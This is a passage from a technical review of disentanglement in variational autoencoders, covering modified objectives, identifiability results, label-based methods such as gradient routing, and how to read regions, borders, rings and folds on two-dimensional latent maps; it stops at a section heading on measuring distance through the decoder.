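The same mechanism is a defect for anyone who wants the best possible model of the data. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) proves that a diagonal posterior leads to an approximately diagonal metric when the decoder never maps two latent points to the same output. The paper describes this as a severe restriction on the decoder and proposes a more flexible posterior. On the evidence above, such a posterior would also remove the main reason for the axes to line up with recognisable factors.

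### Objectives built to strengthen the effect

Several researchers changed the training loss to get more disentanglement than an ordinary VAE provides. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, review the main variants. One can compare them by how they weight the parts of the average KL term. These are the mutual information between input and latent point, and the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior, which splits further into two:

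- Total correlation is the KL divergence between the aggregate posterior and a version of it in which all coordinates are independent. It is zero if knowing one coordinate of an encoded item tells us nothing about the others.
- The per-coordinate mismatch adds up the KL divergences between the distribution of each single coordinate and the prior.

The objectives weight the three parts as follows:

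| Objective | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-coordinate mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE (Higgins and colleagues, 2017) | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih, 2018) | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE (Chen and colleagues, 2018) | 1 | β | 1 |

γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE thus aim at nearly the same thing. Total correlation depends on where the whole dataset lies in the latent space, so both have to estimate it from the small batches of data that they see at each training step.

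The β-VAE worsens reconstruction most directly, because a higher weight on mutual information penalises the model for keeping detail. In the four-direction linear example, the squared error more than doubled between β = 1 and β = 4. Burgess and colleagues reduced this problem in 2018 by replacing β × KL with β × |KL − C|, where C is a target amount of information that starts at zero and rises during training. The penalty is zero when the KL term equals C, so a large β can hold the model to the target without removing all the information.

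Lang and colleagues think heavy compression suits images better than tables of data, because an image's pixels repeat much of the same information, while each column of a table may hold something the others lack. Another way to recover detail is to lower β during training. Allen reduced it from 1 to 0.001 on dSprites and obtained both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement. Holding β constant at either value did not achieve both.

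### What a penalty on total correlation adds

Simon and colleagues dispute the common view that the total correlation term in the loss also explains why ordinary VAEs disentangle. They argue that a normalizing flow trained towards a Gaussian has the same term in its loss, yet its coordinates do not usually disentangle.

A small calculation shows why the term has so little effect at its normal weight. Take two independent factors, each spread evenly over a range, as horizontal and vertical position are in dSprites. Give each its own coordinate, scaled to a variance of 1, and ignore the noise of the posteriors. The encoded data then fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° turns it into a diamond, with these values in nats:

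| Arrangement | Total correlation | Per-coordinate mismatch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one factor per coordinate | 0 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| Diamond, factors mixed | 0.307 | 0.046 | 0.353 |

In the diamond the coordinates depend on each other, since an extreme value of one forces the other to be near zero. But each coordinate taken alone is closer to a Gaussian, and the two changes cancel exactly. They always cancel, because their sum measures how far the aggregate posterior is from a prior that is the same in every direction. Changing β makes no difference, since it multiplies both parts equally. If a VAE or β-VAE tends to learn the square rather than the diamond, the reason must be the diagonal posterior.

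FactorVAE and β-TCVAE break the tie between the square and the diamond by giving total correlation extra weight. If total correlation has a weight of 6 and the other parts a weight of 1, the loss is 5 × 0.307, or about 1.5 nats, higher for the diamond than for the square. The extra weight can separate factors that change the image equally, where the alignment penalty may be weak. It can't separate them if the encoded data have a standard Gaussian distribution, because their total correlation is then zero at every angle.

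Simon and colleagues found that these objectives gave modest gains. The mutual information gap on dSprites was 0.11 for the β-VAE, 0.16 for FactorVAE and 0.18 for β-TCVAE. On 3DShapes it was 0.23, 0.30 and 0.29, but the standard deviation across random starts was between 0.13 and 0.24, so the choice of objective mattered less there than the random start.

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE keep the weight on mutual information at 1, so they add no extra direct penalty for encoding detail. They can still lose some detail when the real factors are dependent. Simon and colleagues give the example of hair length and gender, which are distinct concepts but are correlated in most collections of photographs. A model with a separate coordinate for each would have a positive total correlation, which both methods penalise. It could lower the penalty by encoding one of them less precisely, or by mixing them so that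 the coordinates no longer match the named concepts.

### Ordering coordinates by variance

*PCA-VAE* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) explicitly builds principal directions into the model. The encoder turns an image into a set of features, a layer projects these onto perpendicular directions, and the decoder works from the projection. An update called Oja's rule gradually turns the directions towards those in which the features vary most. The resulting coordinates are uncorrelated and ordered by variance, so a person inspecting them knows which to look at first. Lu and colleagues trained the model on CelebA-HQ, which contains 30,000 face photographs, and report coordinates for pose, lighting and gender cues, although the loss contains no term for disentanglement.

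PCA-VAE has no random draw and no KL term, and it trains on squared reconstruction error alone, so it is not a VAE in the usual sense. Its design guarantees the ordering, so we can't infer from it whether ordinary VAEs find such an order by themselves. The ordering also applies to the encoder's features, and a nonlinear decoder may turn a small change in a feature into a large change in the image. Other versions are easier to survey than the one that reconstructs best, which keeps all the directions at each of 256 grid positions, far more than anyone could inspect one by one.

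### Large variance does not imply a name

Suppose a dataset describes leaves by height and width, each with a variance of 6, and the two have a covariance of 4 because large leaves tend to be both tall and wide. The principal directions are then the sum and the difference of height and width, and the variance along them is 10 and 2 respectively. A linear VAE will use one coordinate for overall size and one for elongation, so neither coordinate will represent height alone. A penalty on total correlation would not help, because height and width are correlated, while size and elongation are not.

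The principal directions can match recognisable factors, but nothing in the loss ensures that they do. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) argues that VAEs disentangle because of the distances that the reconstruction loss assigns to pairs of images, and that these distances correlate with the researchers' chosen factors by accident. In dSprites, for example, moving a shape further usually changes more pixels. If this is right, one could prevent disentanglement under a given reconstruction loss by designing a dataset in which these distances are unrelated to the factors.

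The paper goes too far in denying that the regularisation term or the choice of algorithm matters, because the full-covariance models were trained on the same images as the ordinary ones and still scored much lower. Its argument does apply to the meaning of an aligned axis. The diagonal posterior can line up an axis with a principal direction, but the data and the reconstruction loss determine that direction.

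Even with perfect alignment, two unrelated properties can share one coordinate. Kalinin considers three equally common classes that all vary along the same continuous factor, such as three digits whose strokes range from thin to thick. Giving the digit one coordinate and the thickness another would be easier to read, but Kalinin calculates that this arrangement has a higher loss than one with a single active coordinate. Along that coordinate, the first digit's strokes go from thin to thick, the second's from thick to thin, and the third's from thin to thick again. The loss is lower because recording thickness already requires a narrow posterior on one coordinate, and placing the digits end to end along it avoids the KL penalty for a second coordinate with a narrow posterior.

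Kalinin obtained this result by comparing the losses of several idealised arrangements, and ordinary training may not find the best one. When he trained VAEs with two coordinates on data with three continuous factors, the weakest factor usually disappeared or mixed with the others instead of following the orderly back-and-forth pattern that the theory predicted. If a model does learn such a pattern, someone who decodes only a short stretch of the coordinate will see one digit with strokes of varying thickness and misread the coordinate as encoding thickness.

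## Why retraining can give different coordinates, and what extra information fixes them

A diagonal posterior often constrains the choice of latent axes only weakly, and sometimes not at all, so retraining the same model on the same data may give different coordinates. In an identifiable model, the data and the model's assumptions would fix the coordinates, except for harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

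### Different coordinates for the same data

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that independence between the coordinates is not enough to fix them. They show that for any latent distribution with two or more independent coordinates, infinitely many one-to-one transformations of the latent space leave the distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one.

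For example, suppose that images of a shape vary in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂, and that both are independent standard Gaussians. Rotating the axes by 45° gives the coordinates

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Both a and b have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. They therefore have the same joint distribution as size and brightness. A decoder that computes z₁ = (a − b)/√2 and z₂ = (a + b)/√2, then draws the shape as before, generates the same images equally often. But raising a by 1 now raises both size and brightness by 0.71. After a rotation by any angle that is not a multiple of 90°, changing one coordinate changes both size and brightness.

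The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change. If size and brightness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees turns the square they fill into a diamond. The square is preserved if each coordinate is first transformed to follow a standard Gaussian, and the transformation is reversed after the rotation. For example, the point (0.84, 0.5) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, −0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.24). The new coordinates fill the same square evenly and are still independent, so their total correlation is zero. The extra weight that FactorVAE and β-TCVAE put on total correlation therefore penalises the diamond but not these new coordinates.

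*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the problem remains even with infinite data, although simple supervised methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers would then find the right answer. Statisticians already knew of a similar limit in independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers independent non-Gaussian signals from linear mixtures. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that such recovery is generally impossible for nonlinear mixtures. Locatello and colleagues describe their main addition as explicitly constructing a second set of coordinates that is completely mixed with respect to the first.

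Interpreting a coordinate in one model therefore doesn't show that a retrained model would have a coordinate with the same meaning. David (2025), in *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users*, trained a VAE on the survey responses of 2,058 people and interpreted coordinate 33 as opinion strength. People with high values chose more extreme answers and fewer neutral ones, and the differences were large and statistically significant. This is good evidence about that coordinate in that model, but David acknowledges that the space is identifiable only up to rotation and rescaling, and the theorem also allows nonlinear mixing of the coordinates. Two versions of the model gave similar scatter plots after principal component analysis, but this doesn't show that their coordinates match, because rotating a latent space leaves such a plot unchanged apart from possible reflections.

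### How much the random start matters

Locatello and colleagues then measured how much disentanglement varies in practice. They compared six methods: β-VAE, Burgess and colleagues' version of it with a rising information target, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, and two forms of DIP-VAE, which penalises the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and a prior with independent coordinates. They trained each method on seven datasets at six regularisation strengths, using 50 random seeds per strength to set the initial weights and other random choices in training. This gives 12,600 combinations, consistent with the more than 12,000 models they report.

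The datasets were dSprites, three altered versions of it (with random colours, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*), and three image sets of three-dimensional objects. All models had ten latent coordinates and the same network architecture. Locatello and colleagues fixed the design before running the experiment and rated every model with six disentanglement scores, which rely on the known factors.

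On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% for the seed. A good run at a poor strength often beat a bad run at a good strength. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the seed and the strength matter more than the method. This is true of the two combined, but strength adds only 22 percentage points to the 37% that the method explains. The shares also depend on which strengths they tried.

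Reordering the coordinates or reversing their signs does not change these scores. So if two runs with identical settings get very different scores, their coordinates must differ by more than order and sign, unless the score itself is noisy. Two models with equal scores may still mix the factors differently.

In the same experiment, as regularisation became stronger, the total correlation of the coordinates sampled from the posterior generally fell, but that of the posterior means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between the means. The idle coordinates described earlier could produce this difference between means and samples, since their means are small-scale copies of an active coordinate.

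### Choosing a good run without labels

Computing the six disentanglement scores requires labels. Locatello and colleagues tested whether quantities that need no labels could replace them, including the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the total correlation. Some correlated with the scores in some settings, but the researchers found no consistent pattern.

They also tried choosing the method and strength on one labelled dataset and using them on another. In each of 10,000 trials, they took the settings that scored highest for one seed, trained with a different seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well as the random model.

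| Score used for the comparison | Same dataset | Random dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Random score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%, so settings chosen on one dataset were only slightly better than chance on another. Even with good settings, the user would still need another way to find out which seeds had worked.

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) found a more useful signal by comparing runs. They assume that disentangled models of a dataset resemble each other, while entangled models each mix the factors differently, so a model that agrees with many others is probably disentangled.

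The first assumption depends on a gap in the theorem. Locatello and colleagues' result concerns the distribution of the data, which is the same for the original and the mixed coordinates, but a VAE trains on the ELBO, which can differ between the two when the posterior is diagonal. If it does, factors with clearly different effects on the image should reappear across runs. Locatello and colleagues accept that such biases may make disentanglement possible in practice, but they stress that the model must favour a particular solution and the data must be such that this solution matches the real factors.

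To compare two runs, Duan and colleagues record how every coordinate responds to the same images, then calculate the similarity between each coordinate of one model and each coordinate of the other, ignoring sign and order. For each informative coordinate, they square its similarity to its best match in the other model and divide the result by the sum of its similarities to all of that model's coordinates. The agreement between the two models is the average of these values.

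Suppose each model has two informative coordinates. If each coordinate has a similarity of 0.95 to its counterpart and 0.05 to the other, the agreement is 0.95²/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90. If the second model's axes are rotated by 45°, all the similarities are about 0.7, and the agreement drops to 0.7²/1.4 = 0.35. A model's final rating is the median of its agreements with the other runs.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on 5,400 models, reusing trained models from Locatello and colleagues for dSprites and 3DShapes. Its label-free ranking had an average correlation with four label-based scores of 0.54 when they compared runs with the same settings and 0.60 across settings. The label-based scores correlated with each other only slightly more strongly, at 0.67 on average. In a test on dSprites, comparing each model with five others gave a correlation of 0.51 with one of these scores, and comparing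 it with 45 others gave 0.61.

The method measures stability directly, but stability does not guarantee that the coordinates have the expected meanings. In the earlier example of leaves with correlated height and width, every run could find overall size and elongation, so the runs would agree perfectly even though none had a coordinate for height. Duan and colleagues consider this a strength, since a dataset can have several equally valid descriptions. Colour, for instance, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. Label-based scores penalise a model for learning the description the researchers did not choose.

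The method does not penalise missing factors, which is a more serious limitation for someone surveying a latent space. Duan and colleagues report that models that had learned only some of the factors often scored higher than models that had learned all of them. Selecting for agreement can therefore produce a stable, readable space that omits some factors. The method also cannot find a single good run among many bad ones, because no other run would match it.

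### An observed variable that fixes the coordinates

Another approach is to change the model so that the mixed coordinates no longer fit the data equally well. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that a VAE with any fixed prior is unidentifiable. They replace the fixed prior with one that depends on an additional observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of a measurement. The resulting model, the identifiable VAE or iVAE, needs u for every item. Its main conditions are:

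- For a given value of u, the latent coordinates are independent. Each follows a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian, with parameters that depend on u.
- The decoder never maps two latent points to the same output, and the noise added to its output does not depend on the latent point.
- u takes enough values, and the parameters vary across them in sufficiently different ways. With n coordinates and k varying parameters for each, this requires at least nk + 1 values.

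If both the mean and the variance of each Gaussian vary with u, then k is 2, and a model with ten coordinates needs at least 21 values of u. The ten digit labels in MNIST could fix at most four such coordinates.

To see how u helps, suppose the leaves come from several species, and height and width are independent within each species. In one species, height has a variance of 4 and width a variance of 1. A 45° rotation turns these into size and elongation, which have a correlation of −0.6 within that species and so violate the independence condition. For a single species, rescaling the axes before rotating them would remove this correlation. But if the ratio of the two variances differs between species, no single rescaling works for all of them.

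If only the means differ between species, and the variances of height and width are equal to each other and the same in every species, the rotated coordinates are also independent within each species, so the rotation remains possible. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this case is an exception, so a label that only shifts the mean of a Gaussian prior from class to class does not fix the axes.

Under the conditions above and some smoothness requirements, the data determine the coordinates up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. Retraining may reorder, stretch or reverse the coordinates, but it cannot combine them with one another. The theorem does not show what each coordinate represents, so someone still has to work out that one represents height, for example.

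Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial time series with five latent coordinates and 40 segments of 1,000 observations each, using the segment number as u. They matched each learned coordinate to a true one and averaged the correlations. The iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE did not recover the coordinates well. The test data satisfied the theorem's conditions by design, so the result confirms that training can reach the solution when those conditions hold.

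The assumptions are harder to verify with real data. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) argues that the iVAE's prior cannot represent dependencies between latent coordinates once u is known. If hair length and gender remain correlated among photographs from the same year, the year is not a suitable u for separating them. The guarantee that the VAE learns the right coordinates also assumes unlimited data, an encoder that can represent the exact posterior, and training that reaches the best possible ELBO.

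Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the result also applied to discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that identifiability is achievable for discrete data. But the guarantee is not proven for a VAE that treats each pixel as either black or white, as many MNIST models do.

### Sparse decoders and pairs of examples

*Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) fixes the coordinates without an additional variable by assuming that each observed feature depends on only a few factors. In a table of film ratings, for example, each film is a feature, and its ratings may depend on one or two genres. The paper's sparse VAE learns a weight for each feature-factor pair, and a prior pushes most of these weights towards zero.

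Their proof requires each factor to have at least two anchor features, which depend on that factor alone and in the same way. If the ratings of two films depend only on a taste for science fiction, rotating the latent axes would make both depend on two coordinates, which breaks the assumption. Nobody needs to know in advance which films are the anchors. Under further conditions, one can find them because two anchors for the same factor vary together more strongly than either does with other features.

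The factors may be correlated, unlike the coordinates in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, as long as each factor's variance exceeds its covariance with any other factor. Moran and colleagues give the example of news articles about sports and politics. If every article about one also discussed the other, words about sports would be as strongly correlated with words about politics as with each other, and nothing in the data would distinguish the two topics.

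A small test used 1,000 items with seven features, generated from two factors with a correlation of 0.6. Each model had five latent coordinates. The sparse VAE set the weights of three coordinates to zero and recovered both factors. An ordinary VAE recovered one factor fairly well but missed the other. At every correlation tested, the sparse VAE matched the true factors better than the ordinary VAE, though its performance fell when the correlation rose above 0.4.

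In the ratings of 300 films by 100,000 users, one factor had its largest weights on *The Fifth Element*, *Alien*, *Gattaca* and *Aliens*, and another on animated children's films. A person can inspect these factors by reading a short list of films for each, without decoding any latent points. Such lists do not prove that the factors are identifiable, because non-negative matrix factorisation, a simpler method, also produced interpretable topics.

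On gene measurements from 3,005 mouse brain cells, a classifier identified the cell type with 95% accuracy from the sparse VAE's coordinates and 94% from an ordinary VAE's. Coordinates can therefore predict almost equally well whether or not a theorem fixes them.

The sparse VAE suits tables, in which a column always means the same thing. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that it does not suit images, because a given pixel may show an eye in one photograph and the background in another. It is also slower to train, since the decoder must run once for every feature, and training is not guaranteed to find the solution the theorem describes.

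Pairs of images can provide similar information. Moran and colleagues list paired samples among the forms of weak supervision that others have used to obtain identifiability. Suppose two images show the same object at the same brightness but in different sizes. Only one value differs between them if the coordinates match the factors, but two differ if the axes are rotated by 45°. A training method that favours the fewest changes within each pair therefore tends to favour the unrotated axes.

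Pairs are a weaker kind of supervision than labels because nobody has to name the factor that changed. Consecutive video frames are a natural source of pairs, provided that little changes between frames. But pairs can only separate factors that sometimes change independently. If size and brightness always change together, because objects look brighter as they approach the camera, the pairs can't be used to separate them.

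### Reserving a coordinate for a label

Unlike these methods, a semi-supervised VAE determines in advance what a particular coordinate will mean, by reserving it for a known property. Training ties the coordinate to the label for labelled items, and the encoder infers its value for unlabelled ones.

How much else the variable can encode depends on whether it is discrete or continuous. If it can take only ten values, one for each digit, it carries at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and when it matches the label perfectly it cannot encode anything else. A continuous coordinate has no such limit. For example, it could place every 3 between 2.6 and 3.4 and use the position within that interval to record the slant of the strokes. A classifier could then read the digit from the coordinate without error, but its accuracy would not show that the coordinate also records slant.

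Information about the label can also appear in the other coordinates. *IntroVAC* (Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto, 2020) describes two models, the conditional subspace VAE and the Guided VAE, that train an additional network, called a discriminator, to keep this information in the reserved part of the latent space. Even if a discriminator can't detect the label in the remaining coordinates, a more powerful one might.

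The label does not fix the axes of the remaining coordinates. If their prior is still a standard Gaussian that does not depend on the label, one can still rotate them among themselves. In a model with one labelled coordinate and nine others, only the labelled coordinate keeps its meaning after retraining, and the theorem of Locatello and colleagues still applies to the other nine.

Maggipinto and colleagues take a less restrictive approach. They train a linear classifier for a label, such as whether a face has glasses, together with the encoder and decoder of a model with 256 latent coordinates. The classifier's weights define a direction in the latent space, and moving along it adds or removes the glasses. They state that this does not guarantee that other characteristics stay the same. For instance, if most people with glasses in a dataset are old, the classifier can improve its predictions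 by using signs of age, so moving along the direction may also change age. Their experiments on CelebA nevertheless suggest that the model preserves other characteristics well.

### Gradient routing

Labels can also control which part of a network learns from which data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking selected gradients, which determine how each part of the network changes during training. The network computes its output as usual, and the loss does not have to include the labels. When the network trains on an image of a 3, for example, only the chosen part of the latent space passes gradients back to the encoder.

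Labels can be used in training to give each MNIST digit its own coordinate in a VAE with ten latent coordinates. For each training image, the gradient reaches the encoder only through the coordinate that matches the label. In one model trained this way, with no regularisation beyond the usual KL term, the largest coordinate matched the digit in 92.58% of images. The model's reconstructions were rather poor.

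Training uses the digit labels that name these coordinates, so the result does not show that a VAE would discover digits by itself. The labels also don't fix the sign of each coordinate. Without a further restriction, a coordinate sometimes represented "more of a 5" by negative values, so this model allowed only positive ones. The encoder learns from images of 3s only through the coordinate for 3, so besides indicating a 3, this coordinate has to record slant and stroke thickness if the model is to reproduce them. The other nine coordinates still reach the decoder, and their values for a 3 may carry some of this information by accident.

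Cloud and colleagues checked for such leftovers in a plain autoencoder with 32 latent coordinates. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the coordinates and 5 to 9 to the other half. They also trained a separate decoder on each half to reconstruct all ten digits, without letting these decoders affect the encoder. The decoder for the second half reproduced the digits 5 to 9 but gave nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is a stronger test than checking whether a coordinate responds to its assigned digit, because it can detect information that should be absent.

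The clean separation depended on a heavy penalty on the size of the latent values. Without it, an autoencoder trained on only some of the digits still encodes enough to reconstruct the others, since digits share many strokes. With other settings, the half meant for 5 to 9 still reconstructed 0 to 4 less accurately, but the visible difference was smaller. Cloud and colleagues call this separation "unnatural". The test also shows only which digits each half can reconstruct. The 16 coordinates within a half have no assigned meanings.

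An assigned part can also come to represent related material that nobody labelled. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed learning about the word "California" to a single entry of the vector that passes information between the layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and consider it useful because it can gather a whole topic in one place even when the labels are incomplete. It also makes "California" too narrow a name for the entry.

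## Reading regions, boundaries and distances on a latent map

A two-dimensional latent space is the easiest to inspect, because one can plot every item as a dot and show the decoded image at every point of a grid. Readers can interpret this map without naming its axes, by looking at which regions exist, which of them share a border and how far apart they are. These features may survive a retraining that rotates the map, but each of them can mislead.

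Much of the theory comes from Kalinin's prototype model, which has one image and one Gaussian posterior for each class. The model appears in a single-author manuscript that has not been peer reviewed, and its predictions held only partly when Kalinin trained real networks.

### Borders and blends

Suppose two equally common classes have the prototype images a and −a, and posteriors centred at m and −m with standard deviation s. A latent point z could have come from either class, and by Bayes' rule the logarithm of the odds is 2mz/s². Averaging the two prototypes with these probabilities, as the best decoder does, gives

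output(z) = a × tanh(z/ℓ), where ℓ = s²/m

The tanh function stays close to −1 for very negative numbers, climbs steeply through zero and levels off near 1. The map therefore has two regions where the image hardly changes, separated by a narrow band of blends. Kalinin calls this band a wall and defines it as the area where neither class has a probability above 0.9. It extends about 1.1ℓ on either side of the midpoint.

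In the earlier example with class centres at ±0.94 and s = 0.35, ℓ is 0.13 and the wall spans 15% of the distance between the centres. If the prototypes become ten times as different, the centres barely move, but the wall shrinks to about 6% of the distance. Greater dissimilarity therefore shows up mainly as a thinner wall. A row of ten evenly spaced images from one centre to the other would include two blends in the first case and none in the second, so the second row would seem to switch abruptly from one class to the other.

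Some blends are averages that resemble nothing in the data, while others look like real intermediate states. Kalinin points out that a blend's position at the boundary between classes does not show which kind it is, because the boundary only marks where the classes are hard to tell apart.

Borders do contain some information about similarity. When Kalinin calculated the best layouts for the mean images of up to ten digits on a plane, digits with similar mean images tended to share a border. With one coordinate and three equally common classes, the two most dissimilar classes were always at opposite ends. When the class frequencies also varied, this failed in 164 of 300 random cases, because the best layout puts a rare class at the end of the line even if that places the two most dissimilar classes side by side. So a class may be at the edge of a map because it is unlike the others, or just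 because it is rare.

Kalinin tested the theory of walls by training VAEs with two latent coordinates on small images of the digits 0 and 1, using four values of β from 2 to 16 and three random starts for each. As predicted, the class means moved closer together as β rose. But the measured wall became narrower, although under the theory it should have widened.

The way he measured the wall may explain much of this. He fitted a Gaussian to the posterior means of each class and left out the width of the individual posteriors. When a model is close to posterior collapse, the means contract into a small area while each posterior remains broad, so the means can look sharply divided even though the posteriors overlap almost completely. The prototype model also leaves out the variation among real digits of the same class. The experiment therefore supports the predicted loss of separation but not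 the formula for wall width.

### Where rare classes go

Because the encoded data average to zero at the optimum, a class with 5% of the data must lie 19 times as far from the origin as a class with the other 95%, where the prior density is lower. The smaller class's posterior also becomes narrower, so the class appears as a small, isolated region in the outer part of the map.

The island's size depends on R, the squared distance between the two prototypes divided by 8β times the noise variance. At R = 10, close to the value in the ±0.94 example, Kalinin calculates that the 5% class receives about 0.9% of the prior's probability. At R = 1,000 it receives 0.2%, so a sample of 1,000 points from the prior would contain about two images of this class, compared with about 50 in 1,000 data items. The model may still reconstruct the rare images accurately, so a low reconstruction error does not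 mean that they will appear on a grid.

A rare class may also fail to get its own region. For a class with 1% of the data, a separate region lowers the loss once the squared distance between the prototypes exceeds about 15 times β times the noise variance. But the solution that merges the classes remains stable until the squared distance reaches about 101 times that product, which is also the linear cut-off for an active coordinate. Between these values, the random initialization can determine whether the class gets its own region.

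Adding a latent dimension can help separate a rare class from common ones. In one of Kalinin's calculations, a rare class stayed merged in one dimension but separated in two, where it could move away without crossing the barriers formed by the common classes.

Rare states that resemble a blend of two common ones behave differently. In Kalinin's example, circles and squares are common and rounded squares are rare. The decoder produces something like a rounded square at the boundary between circles and squares, so the rare shape may be encoded there and slightly alter the blends. If so, it is never the most probable class at any point, and a map coloured by the most probable class would not show it. Discarding all ambiguous points, a common precaution when generating images, would remove the rare shape entirely.

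If rounded squares are more common, they can instead form their own layer between the circles and the squares. In one calculation, a layer with 3% of the data received 5.6% of the prior, so rare classes do not always get a smaller share of the prior than of the data.

The outcome also depends on how the loss compares images. In one case, a rounded square that made up 0.1% of the data formed an island when the loss compared individual pixels. When Kalinin blurred the images before comparing them, the same shape was in the wall. The map therefore depends on both the data and the choice of which differences between images count.

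### Decoded grids and encoded data

A grid of decoded images follows the prior, while a scatter plot of encoded items follows the data, and the two can differ greatly around a wall. In the ±0.94 example, the wall contains about 11% of the prior's probability but only 1% of the aggregate posterior. On a 400-point grid spaced according to the prior, about 45 images would be blends, although training rarely sampled points from that area. When the prototypes are ten times as different, the wall still contains about 5% of the prior but less than 0.01% of the aggregate posterior.

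Kalinin shows that for two well-separated classes, the prior puts roughly R times as much probability in the wall between them as the aggregate posterior does. Lowering β increases R, which makes the wall thinner but widens the gap between how often the model generates samples from the wall and how often it encodes data there.

A decoded grid can thus contain many images of a kind that the data lack, and few or none of a rare class that the data contain. Plotting the encoded items over the grid reveals both the blends that have little data near them and any islands of data that fall between grid points. A map of the ratio between the prior and the density of encoded data, such as the one Kalinin made for MNIST, shows where the two differ. His map estimates the density from posterior means alone, so it can make gaps between classes look emptier than they are.

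Under the prototype model, giving a rare class more weight in the loss should enlarge its region on the latent map and shrink the regions of the other classes. Kalinin has not confirmed this effect in trained image networks.

### Rings and blurred centres

Many collections, such as microscope images, show the same object at different orientations. After a full turn the object looks the same again, so on a plane its latent points tend to form a closed loop. In Kalinin's idealised solution the loop is a circle whose radius approaches √2 as the model encodes orientation more precisely, because the mean square of each coordinate is 1 and the two add up to 2.

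Points near the centre of the circle are about equally close to every orientation. The best decoder therefore outputs the average of all orientations there, which for most objects is a blurred disc. This image matches no item in the data, so it is not typical even though the prior peaks at the centre. Lowering β shrinks the blurred area, and its share of the prior falls with the square of β, much faster than the share of a wall between classes.

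If an object looks the same after half a turn, its latent points can go round the ring twice during one full rotation. Kalinin trained models with two latent coordinates on randomly rotated digits and followed individual images through a full turn. For the digits 0, 1 and 8, the path went round twice in 97–100% of cases. Orientations 180° apart were close together on the map, at mean distances of 0.17 to 0.67, compared with 2.7 to 2.8 for orientations 90° apart.

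The model sometimes preserved the difference between inputs that were close together on the ring. For the digit 1, the reconstruction error was 12.7 when measured against the input and 37.3 when measured against the input turned upside down. For the digit 0, the two errors were nearly equal.

The number of turns can also mislead about an object's symmetry. In a model trained on the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8 together, the path of the 3 also went round twice, although a 3 looks different upside down. The digits formed nested rings in this model, with an average radius of 0.40 for 0 and 2.24 for 1, so the distance from the centre mostly reflected the digit, and the angle its orientation. Neither the horizontal nor the vertical coordinate had a simple meaning on its own. Kalinin used images from the training set for these paths, so they do not show how the models would place new digits.

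Giving the model an explicit angle coordinate can remove the ring. The angle lies on a circle, and the decoder produces the object in a standard position and then rotates it by that angle. Every angle gives a valid orientation, so there is no blurred centre, and the remaining coordinates can encode the object's shape.

The latent angle must be a circular variable. If the encoder outputs an ordinary number, that number has to jump at some point as the object makes a full turn, and orientations near the jump decode badly. For an encoder that can resolve five angular frequencies, Kalinin's formula implies that about 5% of orientations decode to an image rotated more than a quarter turn from the correct orientation. A more flexible encoder reduces this error, but lowering β does not.

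Kalinin compared the two approaches on images of the four suits of playing cards, which he rotated and sheared by controlled amounts. In an ordinary VAE, a rotation setting of 120° spread each suit along a strongly curved path. In a VAE with an angle coordinate, each suit formed a more compact group when there was little shear. With strong shear, the groups remained long or branched because the angle coordinate accounts only for rotation. Using this remedy therefore requires knowing beforehand which transformation matters. Kalinin describes the comparison as qualitative.

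### Folds

If the data vary in more ways than the map has coordinates, the map may fold. Two continuous factors can share one coordinate if its range is divided into consecutive segments. The position within a segment gives the first factor, and the segment number gives a coarse value of the second. The first factor rises in one segment and falls in the next, so it does not jump where two segments meet.

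The best number of lines, N, minimises A/N² + ln N. The first term comes from the remaining error in the second factor, and the second from the additional information. A is the second factor's variance divided by 2β times the noise variance. For A = 8, the total is 1.99 with three lines, 1.89 with four and 1.93 with five. Four lines are best by this estimate, and Kalinin found the same number when he optimised the idealised model directly.

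On a folded map, two items that have the same value for the first factor and differ only slightly in the second can be up to two line lengths apart, so distance can greatly exaggerate their difference. Trained networks usually lose or mix the weakest factor rather than fold the map, although some individual paths did fold, such as the path for one suit in the card experiment.

### Measuring distance through the decoder

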